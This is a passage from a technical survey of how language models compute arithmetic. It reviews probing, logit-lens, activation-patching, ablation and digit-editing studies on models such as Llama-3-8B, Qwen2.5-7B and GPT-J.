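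A probe can get a strong correlation on this task from digit count alone, which accounts for about 99% of the variation in a number's logarithm if the numbers are spread evenly within each length. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions for the first operand form bands according to length. By layer 10 they follow the actual value closely, but they become noisier again by layer 30. Even a precision of 1% would not be enough to identify the answer token in Llama-3, since it leaves about ten candidates around 505.

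Both findings can hold for the same state. A linear regression on the two coordinates of a digit circle accounts for about 63% of the variation in the digit. The fit is limited because 0 and 9 are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the number line. A linear probe can therefore recover a rough value even from a purely digit-wise code. The state may also contain a separate direction for magnitude, and Levy and Geva accept that the circles may not be the only representation. A rough value could narrow a sum to about 500 while the digit codes identify it as 505.

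How well a probe recovers the whole value also depends on the shape it assumes the number's representation has. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built from sine waves decode numbers nearly perfectly from their tokens' input embeddings in several models, but not in OLMo 2 32B. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds that such probes also do best overall on input numbers across the layers of six models. Poor decoding by a simpler probe therefore doesn't show that the exact value is missing.

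### The carry behind the first digit

In the earlier example of 147+255, the first digit is 3 or 4 depending on whether the units produce a carry. In 147+293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the hundreds column receives a carry whatever the units are. Even for 147+255, a model that writes one digit at a time only needs to know whether the units produce a carry before it writes its first answer token, not the units digit of the sum.

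Baeumel and colleagues claim, partly on the basis of probes, that models look only one column ahead. They trained linear probes on 4,500 three-digit additions to read each digit of the sum from the final position. All three digits were highly decodable in Llama-3-8B, which writes the whole sum as one token, but only the hundreds digit was in Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. In those two models, the probes read the tens digit better than the units digit, where accuracy stayed below 24% at every layer.

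Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemma and Mistral don't use the units when they generate the first digit. But a state could encode whether the units produce a carry without encoding the units digit of the sum. A probe for that carry would be a more direct test. The models' accuracy on the first digit, measured on sets of 100 problems, also suggests that they use the units to some extent.

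| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the units | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 9 | no | 252+163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
| 9 | yes | 246+155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |
| 9 | no | 256+142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |

A model that predicted the carry without any information about the units would average 50% over the last two rows. Mistral averages 74% and Gemma about 84%.

Wen and colleagues offer an alternative account that allows for partial information. They define a carry potential, which for the hundreds column is the tens sum divided by 10 plus the units sum divided by 100, and the true carry is this number rounded down. The potential is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01 for 246+155, 0.98 for 256+142, and 1.15 for 252+163. They propose that a model estimates the potential with noise and makes a mistake when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. In Qwen3-4B, they found that last-layer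 states for the same column sum changed smoothly with the potential.

The two accounts make different predictions when the tens digits add up to 9. A noisy estimate should cause fewer errors when the units digits add up to 0 (a potential of 0.90) than when they add up to 9 (0.99). A strict one-digit lookahead should cause the same number of errors in both cases. Wen and colleagues worked with sums of three ten-digit numbers, so their account still needs testing on short prompts.

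Llama-3 answered every problem in the two difficult sets correctly, as expected of a model that must compute all three digits to produce one token. Errors returned when the answer took two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the first token is "223", and its last digit depends on a carry that starts in the tens column. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in such problems.

### Probing wrong answers

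When a model writes the wrong first digit, the state may still contain information about the right one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested this with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and writes one digit at a time. On 319,972 additions with three-digit operands and sums below 1,000, the model made 3,329 mistakes, and all but one had a wrong hundreds digit.

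Sun and colleagues selected 800 problems, about half of which the model had answered correctly, and used 70% of them for training. From the state at "=", they trained one set of probes to predict the first digit the model produced and another to predict the correct first digit. In the last four or five layers, accuracy reached about 92% for the produced digit and over 90% for the correct one.

These figures combine right and wrong answers, but they still limit how badly the probes could have done on the wrong ones. Suppose half the answers were wrong and a probe found the correct digit in 90% of all cases. Even if all its failures fell on the wrong answers, it would have found the correct digit for 80% of those. A probe that could only read the model's own choice would have failed on every wrong answer. Sun and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether the model was about to make a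 mistake, and most of these were over 90% accurate. Results for another model, Phi-3, were similar.

Circular probes and ten-way linear classifiers worked, but a linear regression on the digit failed at every layer. This would be expected if the answer's digits lie on a circle, as Levy and Geva found for input numbers. Linear regression needs a single direction along which the digits rise steadily from 0 to 9, and a circle has no such direction. A ten-way classifier can use a separate direction for each digit, and the direction towards a digit's point on the circle gives that digit the highest score.

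Sun and colleagues considered whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, small neural networks recovered the individual digits of the operands with 88–100% accuracy, but no probe could recover the sum until much later layers. They argue that a probe capable of adding would already have succeeded at layer 5. This argument is not conclusive, because 560 training problems may be too few for a probe to learn addition from scratch but enough for it to learn to finish a calculation that the model has partly done. They conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result.

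Probes could also use regular patterns in the model's mistakes. If Gemma 2 usually misses a carry when the tens digits add up to 9, a probe trained on hundreds of such mistakes could learn when to raise the model's digit by one. The state would then contain enough information to correct the answer, without containing a correct answer that the model had computed but failed to write.

Wen and colleagues describe a geometry that suggests how one state can reveal both the digit the model writes and the correct digit. In a two-dimensional map of Qwen3-4B's last layer, states cluster by the written digit, and each cluster divides further by the true carry. Mistakes tend to lie near the edge of a cluster, close to the neighbouring digit's cluster. Which side of the boundary a state falls on then gives the written digit, and its position near that boundary points to the correct one.

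### How much the probe computes

The user who tested the natural language autoencoder on multiplication in Qwen2.5-7B also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the digit that Qwen would write. At layer 20 of 28, the probe was right 50.8% of the time, and Qwen's digit was among its top three predictions 90% of the time. The probe at layer 5 was about as confident, though Qwen has probably not started multiplying there, so the layer 20 result may not mean that Qwen has done much of the multiplication by then.

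A simpler explanation, raised in discussion of these results, is that attention has already brought information about the operands to this position and the probe does some of the calculation. In LLaMA-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues could read an operand's value at every later token of the prompt, although less accurately at the last one. The leading digit of a product depends mainly on the sizes of the operands, which a linear probe can combine. A probe can also be confident and wrong, so its accuracy at layer 5 would be a better comparison than its confidence.

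There are limits to what a linear probe can add, and the units digit of a sum shows one of them. Suppose the state represents the operands' units digits separately, so that each contributes its own amount to every score. Take only the digits 0 and 5, and let D be the score for "0" minus the score for "5". The probe needs D to be positive for 0+0 and 5+5, which both end in 0, and negative for 0+5 and 5+0. But since the contributions simply add up,

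D(0,0) + D(5,5) = D(0,5) + D(5,0)

and a positive number cannot equal a negative one. No linear probe can get all four cases right.

Decoding the units digit with a linear probe across sums of all sizes is therefore better evidence of computation than decoding a carry or a rough value. The probes of Baeumel and colleagues on Llama-3 provide this evidence, as do Yan's digit probes in the late layers. Yan's sum probes do not, because within a band such as 500 to 509 a probe could identify the sum from its total value, which is linear in the operands.

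The argument holds only if nothing has mixed the two digits. Even an MLP with random weights mixes its inputs non-linearly, which may be enough for a probe to succeed. Researchers use several controls to check for this and other problems.

| Control | What success on the control would mean |
|---|---|
| Train the probe on shuffled labels | The probe can score well by fitting noise |
| Predict the label from the operands themselves | The label follows from the operands by a simple rule |
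| Probe an untrained copy of the model | The architecture alone makes the label decodable |
| Probe an earlier layer or another position | The information is available before the supposed computation, or outside it |

Training on shuffled labels is most useful as a control when a probe has almost as many weights as training examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) uses this control for regressions on number sequences, with 4,500 training examples for 4,096 weights. Probes trained on the true labels consistently decoded the step between the numbers. The control rules out a statistical accident, but a probe that adds the operands itself would still pass it, because shuffling destroys the relation between the operands and the label.

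### Decodable but unused

A quantity can pass several of these controls and still play no part in the route by which a model reaches its answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The inputs are a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15, since 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. The models were right on 99.83% of combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

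The formula suggests that a model might compute B^D, then N/B^D, then the rounded quotient. Linear probes decoded all three at the token that gives D, with an R² of 1.00 for B^D at layer 0 and 0.96 for both quotients at layer 2. Probes decoded the final answer best near the end of the model, at an output position, with an R² of 0.94. These results suggest that the model calculates the answer in stages.

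Regressions on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotients, so the probes were not just relying on a simple relation to the inputs. The results from untrained models give more reason for caution, because the intermediate quantities were already substantially decodable before training, in some cases almost as well as after it.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions receive from the D token. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the vectors that attention reads from that token with those from another prompt. When the other prompt had a different N or B, the model kept its original answer every time, whereas the answer should have changed if the output positions were reading a quotient there. When only D differed, the model gave the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. The quotients were decodable at that token, but the output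 positions used it only for D.

A search for the attention routes that matter found that N, B and D reach the output positions mostly by separate routes and come together late. With only about 20% of the candidate connections kept, the models still answered 93.4% of problems correctly.

The result is narrower than the title may suggest. Darade and Thorat did not determine how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the models may still divide at those positions. They also studied small models that had learned a single task. For "42+35=", the warning applies most directly to intermediate quantities such as carries, because a sum that a probe reads at the final position is at least where the model forms its answer.

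Low probe accuracy can mislead as well. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, the states at the objects' positions influenced the model's answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layers, probes could read the count there accurately, but the states no longer affected the answer.

A probe may also decode a quantity correctly using a direction that does not affect the model's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines this with people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had shown that changing the state along a suitable direction changes the year the model gives, so if a probe's direction has no such effect, the problem must be in the probe. The paper argues that this is more likely when training does not penalise large weights, because the probe can then rely on features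 that predict the label but have little influence on the output.

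## Changing the final position's state and watching the answer

Lenses and probes cannot show whether a model uses the information they detect, so researchers also change the model's states during a run and check which number it produces.

### Patching and ablation on a pair of sums

In activation patching, a researcher runs a source prompt, such as "42+35=" (answer 77), and saves the state at "=" after a chosen block. The researcher then runs a target prompt, such as "16+23=" (answer 39), replaces its state at "=" after the same block with the saved one, and lets the later blocks run as usual. The other positions keep the target's states, so attention in the later blocks can still bring information about 16 and 23 to the final position.

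If the model answers 77, the saved state contained enough information for the later blocks to produce the source's sum, and no information added afterwards overrode it. If the model still answers 39, later attention probably supplied the target's operands again. An answer of 65 would suggest that the saved state contributed 42 and later attention contributed 23. Researchers who count only exact copies of the source's answer as successes would record both 65 and 39 as failures. Researchers can also do the reverse and overwrite every position except the final one.

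Ablation removes information without substituting information from another prompt. A researcher can set an attention component's output to zero, or replace a state with its average over many prompts. An average over thousands of sums keeps what the prompts have in common, such as the expectation that a number comes next, but loses the particular operands. If the model stays accurate, it can answer without what was removed. A large drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because later blocks may have failed only because the state was unlike any they normally receive.

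### How little communication Llama-3-8B needs

Mamidanna and colleagues used ablations to find how little communication between positions Llama-3-8B needs to do arithmetic. Their reduced model has three stages.

In blocks 0 to 14 of 32, every token waits. No state may carry information about an operand other than its own token. To enforce this, they replace the state x(t) at each position t after block 14 with

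x̃(t) = average of x(t) over prompts that have the same token at position t

which they call context-aware mean ablation. For "42+35=", the state at "35" becomes an average over prompts that start with "a+35", with a random, and the state at "=" becomes an average over all prompts "a+b=". The state at "42" stays the same, because nothing in front of it varies. The averages keep general information, such as that 35 is the second number in an addition.

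In blocks 15 and 16, which transfer the operands, the final position may attend to every token, while each other token may attend only to itself and the start-of-text token. In the remaining 15 blocks, the final position may also attend only to itself and the start-of-text token. The start-of-text token must stay available because performance collapses without it, even though it contains nothing about the operands.

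They score the reduced model by its faithfulness, the share of prompts that the full model answers correctly on which the reduced one is also correct. On sums of three numbers from 0 to 100, faithfulness was 0.995. It collapsed if the tokens waited for one more block or if the transfer stopped after block 15. (The paper's text once gives 14 waiting layers, but its figures and stated conditions imply 15.)

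Both transfer blocks also matter in the otherwise intact model. Blocking the final position's attention to the operands in block 15 alone greatly reduced performance on every task, and blocking it in block 16 alone hurt performance on all but two. The transfer requires few heads. On three-number sums, the reduced model still reached 95.5% accuracy with 59 of the 64 heads in these two blocks removed. Of the remaining five, two in block 15 attend to the second and third operands, and one in block 16 attends to the first.

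The same three-stage design works less well on other tasks and models.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 0.995 | 0.995 | not tested | not tested |
| A+B | 0.854 | 0.771 | 0.620 | 0.647 |
| A−B | 0.987 | 0.889 | 0.551 | 0.506 |
| A×B | 0.710 | 0.503 | 0.780 | 0.794 |
| A÷B | 0.887 | 0.779 | 0.490 | 0.440 |

Faithfulness is surprisingly lower for adding two numbers than for adding three. The prompt format is a likely cause, since the two-number prompts have no spaces. When Mamidanna and colleagues instead wrote "The sum of A and B is ", faithfulness on the same task was 1.000. But on prompts written like "42+35=", the reduced model loses about one correct answer in seven, so two blocks of transfer do not fully explain how the model answers them.

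In the best versions for Pythia and GPT-J, the waiting period lasts only 9 blocks, and the transfer then needs 7 or 8. Both models get little more than half of two-number additions right, and their faithfulness declines gradually as the restrictions tighten, with no sharp boundary like Llama's. They may spread the transfer over more blocks, or they may lack a consistent method for the reduced model to preserve.

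The reduced Llama-3-8B fails almost completely on word problems and code. The full model answers 99.8% of prompts like "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have" correctly, but the reduced model's faithfulness is 0.005 on these prompts and 0.001 on a line of Python that prints a+b. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that such prompts need further components that interpret the text. The reduced model also stops earlier tokens from exchanging information after block 14 and limits the transfer to two blocks. Either restriction could cause the failure, so it doesn't show that the addition itself moves to another position.

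### Does the model add A and B first?

Llama-3-8B does not need to compute a partial sum before the final position to answer a prompt like "12+30+25=". A model could add 12 and 30 at the token "30" and leave only the last addition for the final position, but the reduced model, which cannot do this, still gets almost every sum right. The full model might compute a partial sum anyway and make little use of it.

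The model could still compute a partial sum at the final position. The three operands arrive there within two blocks, and the 15 blocks that follow leave room for one addition after another. The first operand arrives last, so the order of arrival gives no particular reason to think that the model computes A+B first.

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) used the logit lens to look for intermediate results in Llama-3.2-3B. The intermediate result became the top-ranked token in 2,799 of 4,401 prompts (63.6%), at layers between 16 and 27, and in every case only after the MLP. This suggests that some models calculate in steps, but the logit lens cannot show that the next step uses the result. The swaps of 21 and 42 in Claude, described earlier, are better evidence that it does, though for a different model and a nested expression.

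Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked whether Qwen2.5-7B passes an intermediate result from one position to another. Each prompt defines two letters, for example a = 2+b and b = 3+1, and asks for a. The model answers directly. Five tokens lie between the end of the equation for b and the position that produces the answer. If the model computed b = 4 at the end of that equation and passed it on through these five tokens, replacing their states should change the answer.

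Merin paired prompts that share an answer but differ in b, to separate b from the final answer. For example, a = 2+b with b = 4 and a = 1+b with b = 5 both give 6. If the replaced states carried b = 5 into the first prompt, the model should answer 7, which is wrong for both prompts. Replacing all five states after every layer produced the predicted answer in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, while replacing the state at the operand that differed produced it in 88–90%. The model therefore took the operands from their own tokens and did not relay a finished value of b.

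When the paired prompts had different answers, the same five-token replacement gave the other prompt's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly because of the "=" just before the answer position. A weak early version of the answer or copies of the operands could cause this. Merin's results come from single-digit problems in one model, but like the results for Llama-3-8B, they suggest that the model completes the calculation late, near the position that produces the answer.

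### When the final position takes over

Yan located the point in Llama-3-8B where the final position's state begins to determine the answer by patching that state between pairs of three-digit additions that the model solves correctly. A patch counted as successful only if the model then produced exactly the source prompt's sum.

| Layer as printed | Patch the final position only | Patch all other positions |
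|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0% | about 99% |
| 17–32 | 100% | about 0% |

Up to layer 16, the answer follows the states at the earlier tokens. One layer later, it follows the final position's state.

Yan also set all attention outputs to zero from a given layer to the end of the model. The paper's text and table disagree by one layer about where attention last matters, and only the table agrees with Mamidanna and colleagues that it is block 16 (Yan's layer 17). The patching results also support the table. Overwriting the other positions after printed layer 16 changes the answer, and this change can reach the final position only through attention in later layers. If attention from layer 17 onwards did not matter, the patch should have had no effect.

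The two papers' results are harder to reconcile at block 15. Mamidanna and colleagues found that removing attention in this block causes a large drop, so after it the final position should already have received some of the target's operand information. Yet when Yan overwrote the other positions at that point, the model still gave the source's sum about 99% of the time, as if block 16 could supply everything. Yan's table gives one rounded figure for the whole range of layers, so the value at the boundary may be lower. The prompts also differ, and block 15 may bring in information that is the same across all of Yan's prompts.

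Zeroing attention after block 16 also removes the heads in blocks 26 and 28 whose outputs showed the correct answer under the logit lens. Since accuracy hardly changes, the model can produce the right answer on these problems without them. After block 16, only the final position's own state and 15 more MLPs remain.

### A copied state contains the operands too

Patching the whole state changes the answer whether that state contains the sum or only the operands. Patching in a state that held only 42 and 35 would still make the model answer "16+23=" with 77, because the later MLPs could add them. The jump from 0% to 100%, which Yan calls the result-writing boundary, coincides with the last block in which attention brings in operands, so the operands' arrival is enough to explain it.

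Merin measured how much a copied operand can contribute to such an effect. In a version of the task where Qwen2.5-7B writes b before a, Merin took the state at the end of the equation for b and replaced only its components along the directions that distinguish values of b with those from another prompt. The model then wrote the other prompt's value in 30% of pairs. But the last token of the equation is one of the operands. When Merin excluded the directions that represent this digit, the share fell to 2%, so most of the apparent effect of a computed b came from a copy of the operand.

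The stricter method can detect a computed value when one is present. Applied one token before the model writes b, it changed the written value in 61% of pairs, while replacing random directions had no effect.

Another way to reduce the influence of individual operands is to average the states from several problems with the same answer, such as 42+35, 10+67 and 61+16, which all equal 77. The average keeps what the states have in common and blurs the rest. If patching it into a different sum makes the model answer 77, the effect does not depend on any particular pair of operands.

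For addition, this test has a gap. Suppose the state is a·p + b·q, with one direction for the size of each operand. Over all pairs of non-negative integers that add up to 77, both operands average 38.5, so the mean state is

38.5p + 38.5q

The later blocks can still add these two values and get 77. Averaging removes digit codes much better. If the units digit of each operand is represented as a point on a circle, the points for different digits nearly cancel out in the average. A successful patch with an average is therefore evidence against a model that still needs the operands' exact digits, but not against one that adds their overall sizes.

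The gap is smaller for multiplication. Over 7×24, 8×21 and 12×14, taken in both orders, each operand averages about 14.3, and 14.3 × 14.3 is roughly 205 instead of 168. The averaged operands would still give the right product only if they were encoded as logarithms.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team informally tried three kinds of patch on multiplication in Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts like "For example, 7x24=168". Each digit is a separate token in Qwen, so the experiment used the states at "=" and at the digits of the answer. Each of these states helps predict the next token.

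| Scheme | State that replaces the original |
|---|---|
| By digit | Average over problems whose answer has a given digit in a given place |
| By whole answer | Average over problems with exactly the same answer, with a separate average for each position |
| Single prompt | State from one arbitrary problem with the desired answer |

With all three schemes, the patched-in answer was very unlikely at layer 20 of 28. Its probability rose over layers 22 to 24, with some variation between digits and schemes, and levelled off by layer 24.

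The averages therefore worked about as early as the state from a single prompt. By layer 24, the digit Qwen writes seems to depend on something shared by all problems with that digit, whatever their operands. The averages by digit are especially informative because products of very different sizes can have a 6 in the tens place. This is better evidence than Yan's whole-state patches that the state represents the result, although it concerns a different operation in a different model.

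The failure at layer 20 is limited evidence because the single-prompt patch also fails there, even though it copies everything the state contains, including any operands that have arrived. Either some operands had not yet arrived, or later attention brought in the target problem's operands. Merin's experiments on two-step additions in the same model support this. Changing the state at an operand's own token after layer 22 redirected the answer in 40–70% of pairs, but the same change after layer 23 did so in only 1–2%. When the paired problems had different answers, the state at the answer position after layer 23 determined the answer in 76–95% of cases. The final position's state thus seems to start determining the answer about four fifths of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about halfway through Llama-3-8B.

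### Control before visibility

In both models, the final position's state determines the answer before the logit lens shows it. In Llama-3-8B, the state begins to control the answer after block 16, but the correct token doesn't commonly appear in the lens's top three until around block 24. In the multiplication experiment on Qwen, the patches had their full effect by layer 24, where the probability under the lens had barely begun to change.

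The two models probably compute different things during the gap. Llama's whole-state patches start to work as soon as the operands have arrived, so the following blocks may still be adding them for part of the gap. In Qwen, averages over problems with the same digit already work at the start of the gap, so there is less arithmetic left to do. The last few layers could then mostly be converting the result into the right digit's output vector. The researcher who ran the patches also suggested that a change of basis might reveal a finished answer in the state by then.

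The state has only a small component along the answer's output vector at this stage, so it probably controls the answer mainly through other directions.

In Merin's results on Qwen, a trained probe at the answer position decoded the final answer with 42% accuracy after layer 20, 77% after layer 24 and 85% after the last layer. Most of the improvement falls within the layers where patching starts to work, so the state becomes easier to decode at about the point where it starts to determine the model's answer. The answer appears in the model's own readout later than this.

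### Editing one digit of the sum

Replacing a whole state changes everything about a problem at once. Yan also tried to change only one digit of the sum, for example to make Llama-3-8B answer 453 when the correct answer is 423.

The method is a difference of means. For sums in the 400s, Yan averages the final position's state over the problems whose tens digit is 5 and subtracts the average over the other problems in the 400s:

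r(5) = mean of h for sums 450–459 − mean of h for the other sums in the 400s

Scaling r(5) to length 1 gives the direction û(5), and û(2) comes from the same calculation for the digit 2. The edit removes some of one and adds some of the other:

h′ = h − β û(2) + α û(5)

Yan sets α and β to either half or the full length of the corresponding difference, chooses between these settings on a small set of problems, and uses that choice for the rest. The later blocks run unchanged, and only an answer of exactly 453 counts as a success.

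These are moderate changes. If the ten possible tens digits are equally common and μ(v) is the average state for digit v, then r(v) is 10/9 of the difference between μ(v) and the overall average. At full strength, the edit therefore moves the state by

(10/9) (μ(5) − μ(2))

which is slightly more than the average distance between a sum in the 420s and one in the 450s.

Such edits work when the directions come from problems with the same hundreds digit as the edited problem. But directions learned from sums in the 400s largely fail to turn 723 into 753. The same happens with the units digit when the tens digit differs. The failures are worse for larger digit changes. Yan links this to carrying, but replacing one digit of a sum never produces a carry, so there must be another reason.

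The geometry shows why a direction stops working. Yan compared the directions for the same digit sum (the total of two operand digits in one column, before any carry) in different contexts (the digit sum in the next column to the left).

| Layer as printed | Average cosine, units sum across tens contexts | Average cosine, tens sum across hundreds contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
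| 24 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 28 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

Just after the operands have arrived, one direction per digit sum is a fair approximation in every context. By layer 28, the directions for the same units sum in two different contexts are about 66° apart on average. The late layers therefore have no single direction for "the units are 3", and no single answer direction for all sums. A direction averaged over all contexts would fit none of them well.

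This may happen because Llama-3 has a separate output vector for each sum. Near the end of the model, changing 423 to 453 requires moving the state along u(453) − u(423), while changing 723 to 753 requires moving it along u(753) − u(723). These directions need not be parallel. If the early state represents digits separately and later layers combine them into a vector for the full number, the directions would diverge with depth, as they do in the table. Comparing Yan's directions with the differences between output vectors would test this explanation.

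Yan found that a rotation can repair the directions. For each pair of contexts, Yan fitted the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best maps one set of directions onto the other within a small subspace. After this step, the average cosine between matching directions is at least 0.99 in every layer from 17 to 28. The rotated directions restore most of the edits' success, but random rotations and rotations fitted for a different context do not.

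The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it seems, because a rotation can map one set of unit vectors onto another whenever the angles within each set match. If the average states for ten digits were unrelated vectors of equal length in a high-dimensional space, the ten difference directions would all lie at nearly the same angle to one another in every context, and a rotation could match any two such sets. Yan also appears to fit each rotation to all the directions in the new context, including those it then has to reproduce. The edits confirm that the reproduced directions work, but not that a model-wide rule predicts them. Fitting the rotation on some digits and testing it on others would show whether such a rule does.

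The difference of means also shares a weakness with averaged patches. Problems with sums in the 450s have larger operands than those in the 420s, by about 15 each on average. An edit could therefore work by making both operands slightly larger, which would raise the model's answer by about 30. But such a shift should work equally well for sums in the 700s, and in the late layers the edits do not. The digits of the result explain the late-layer edits better, and the edits suggest that later blocks use those digits partly independently of one another.

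Yan learned all directions from the template "Calculate: a+b = " and applied them under three paraphrases. Success rates were close to the original ones for two paraphrases but markedly lower for the third, which Yan does not explain. The directions therefore carry over to some other wordings, but they do not represent the digits in a way that holds for all wordings.

### Are the edited states realistic?

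All these experiments assume that the model treats an altered state as it would treat a natural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily this assumption can fail. If a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. They also found that several common editing methods, including mean differences, produced states in real models that departed from the natural distribution.

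A departure can be harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the model. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs never activate, because the edit might then produce the expected answer through a mechanism that is absent from normal runs.

Yan's whole-state patches avoid part of this problem because the model itself produced every state they insert. The combination is still unnatural, since the final position's state comes from one arithmetic problem and the other positions' states come from another. After block 16, this mismatch hardly matters, because attention no longer affects the answer. Averages and digit edits are more likely to insert states that never occur naturally. The average of several natural states can be such a state, just as the average of points around a circle lies in its empty centre.

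For arithmetic, the best-documented danger is that an unrealistic state makes a model fail. Besides context-aware averaging, Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of preventing tokens from exchanging information about the operands in the early blocks. They copied the input embeddings directly into the later block, averaged over random text instead of arithmetic prompts, let each token attend only to itself and the start-of-text token, or ran each token in a separate prompt. Faithfulness was zero with all four. From these results alone, they might have concluded that the model needs this early exchange, but the context-aware averages show that it does not.

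A false success is harder to get by accident, because the model has to produce one particular number out of about a thousand. An edit could still cause one by directly raising the desired token's score. Late digit edits might partly do this. If the added direction raises the scores of all the tokens from 450 to 459, the units digit already in the state could then pick out 453. This would show that the state contains the units digit in a usable form, but not that the model normally sets the tens digit this way.

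Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often successful edits depend on unusual activity in later layers. After each edit, they forced the later MLP neurons back into their range in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. In unmodified versions of GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, no successful whole-state patch depended heavily on activity outside this range, and at most 0.2% of successful mean-difference edits did.

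Their tasks involved verb agreement, pronouns and names, not arithmetic. They also planted hidden routes in the models to measure what the check misses. It caught 80–94% of the successes that depended on a route when the route pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Averaging over many sums could produce such a combination, so the low rates are more reassuring for Yan's whole-state patches than for the averages in Qwen or the digit edits.

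## Which attention heads and MLP layers write the answer

To find which attention heads and MLPs write the answer to the final position, researchers replace one component's output at a time. Patching the whole state at that position shows only when the state starts to determine the answer.

### Swapping one component at a time

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, did this mainly with GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Their prompts ask questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" after two solved examples. They saved every attention and MLP output from one question, ran a second question with different operands, and replaced one of its outputs with the saved one. They then measured how far the probabilities had moved from the second question's answer, r′, towards the first question's answer, r:

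IE = ½ [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

IE is the indirect effect, P is a probability in the unchanged run, and P\* is the same probability after the replacement. If a replacement raises the probability of r from 1% to 3% and lowers that of r′ from 80% to 40%, the two terms are 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5.

The first MLP had a large effect at the operand tokens. At the final position, the large effects came from attention in layers 11–18 and from the MLPs around layer 20. These attention layers overlap with the blocks where Mamidanna and colleagues' reduced GPT-J transfers the operands.

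A second experiment used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Replacing an output that contains only the sum should then change nothing, but replacing one that contains operands should still disturb the answer. The effect of replacing attention outputs was spread over the layers much as before, peaking at layer 13, while the effect of replacing late MLP outputs nearly disappeared.

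The raw effects in the two experiments are not comparable. When r and r′ are the same token, the formula reduces to ½(x + 1/x) − 1, where x is P\*(r)/P(r), so any change in that token's probability, up or down, raises the effect. When the answers differ, r starts with a tiny probability that can grow a hundredfold. Stolfo and colleagues also report a fairer measure, the share of all MLP effects (on a log scale) that comes from the final position in the second half of the model.

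| Model | Different answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The large drop in every row is good evidence that these MLPs write something about the result. In GPT-J, layers 19 and 20 have the largest effects when the answers differ, and layers 14–18 when the answers are the same, so the earlier MLPs seem to work on the operands and the later ones to write the result to the residual stream.

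The importance of the late MLPs varies across prompts that end in a number. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt ("Paul has...") and 4.2% for factual questions.

An experiment on three-operand questions is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning raised Pythia-2.8B's accuracy to about 40% and the late MLPs' share from 13.5% to 24.7%. But their share when the answer stayed the same also doubled, from 6.7% to 13.6%, so the added activity may concern the operands as much as the result.

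### The heads that carry the operands

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* repeated this kind of patching on Llama-3-8B with bare prompts such as "226-68=" and tested attention heads individually. Very few heads had much effect, and each of those copies information from the position of one operand or the operator to the final position.

*Modular Arithmetic* replaced whole attention outputs in pairs of additions that share one operand. In Llama-3-8B, the second operand arrives in layer 15 and the first in layer 16, the same two layers that Mamidanna and colleagues found necessary. The operands start to arrive at layer 17 in OLMo 2 7B and only at layer 28 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, so a late answer in Gemma may partly reflect the late arrival of its operands.

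Llama-3-8B hardly needs attention after block 16, so the MLPs at the final position have to produce the answer from the operands that attention has brought there. Researchers largely agree on this, but they give different accounts of how the MLPs compute it.

### Neurons as simple rules

A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so its direct effect on the tokens' logits keeps the same pattern and changes only in strength or sign. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* examines when each important neuron is active and which number tokens' logits its vector raises.

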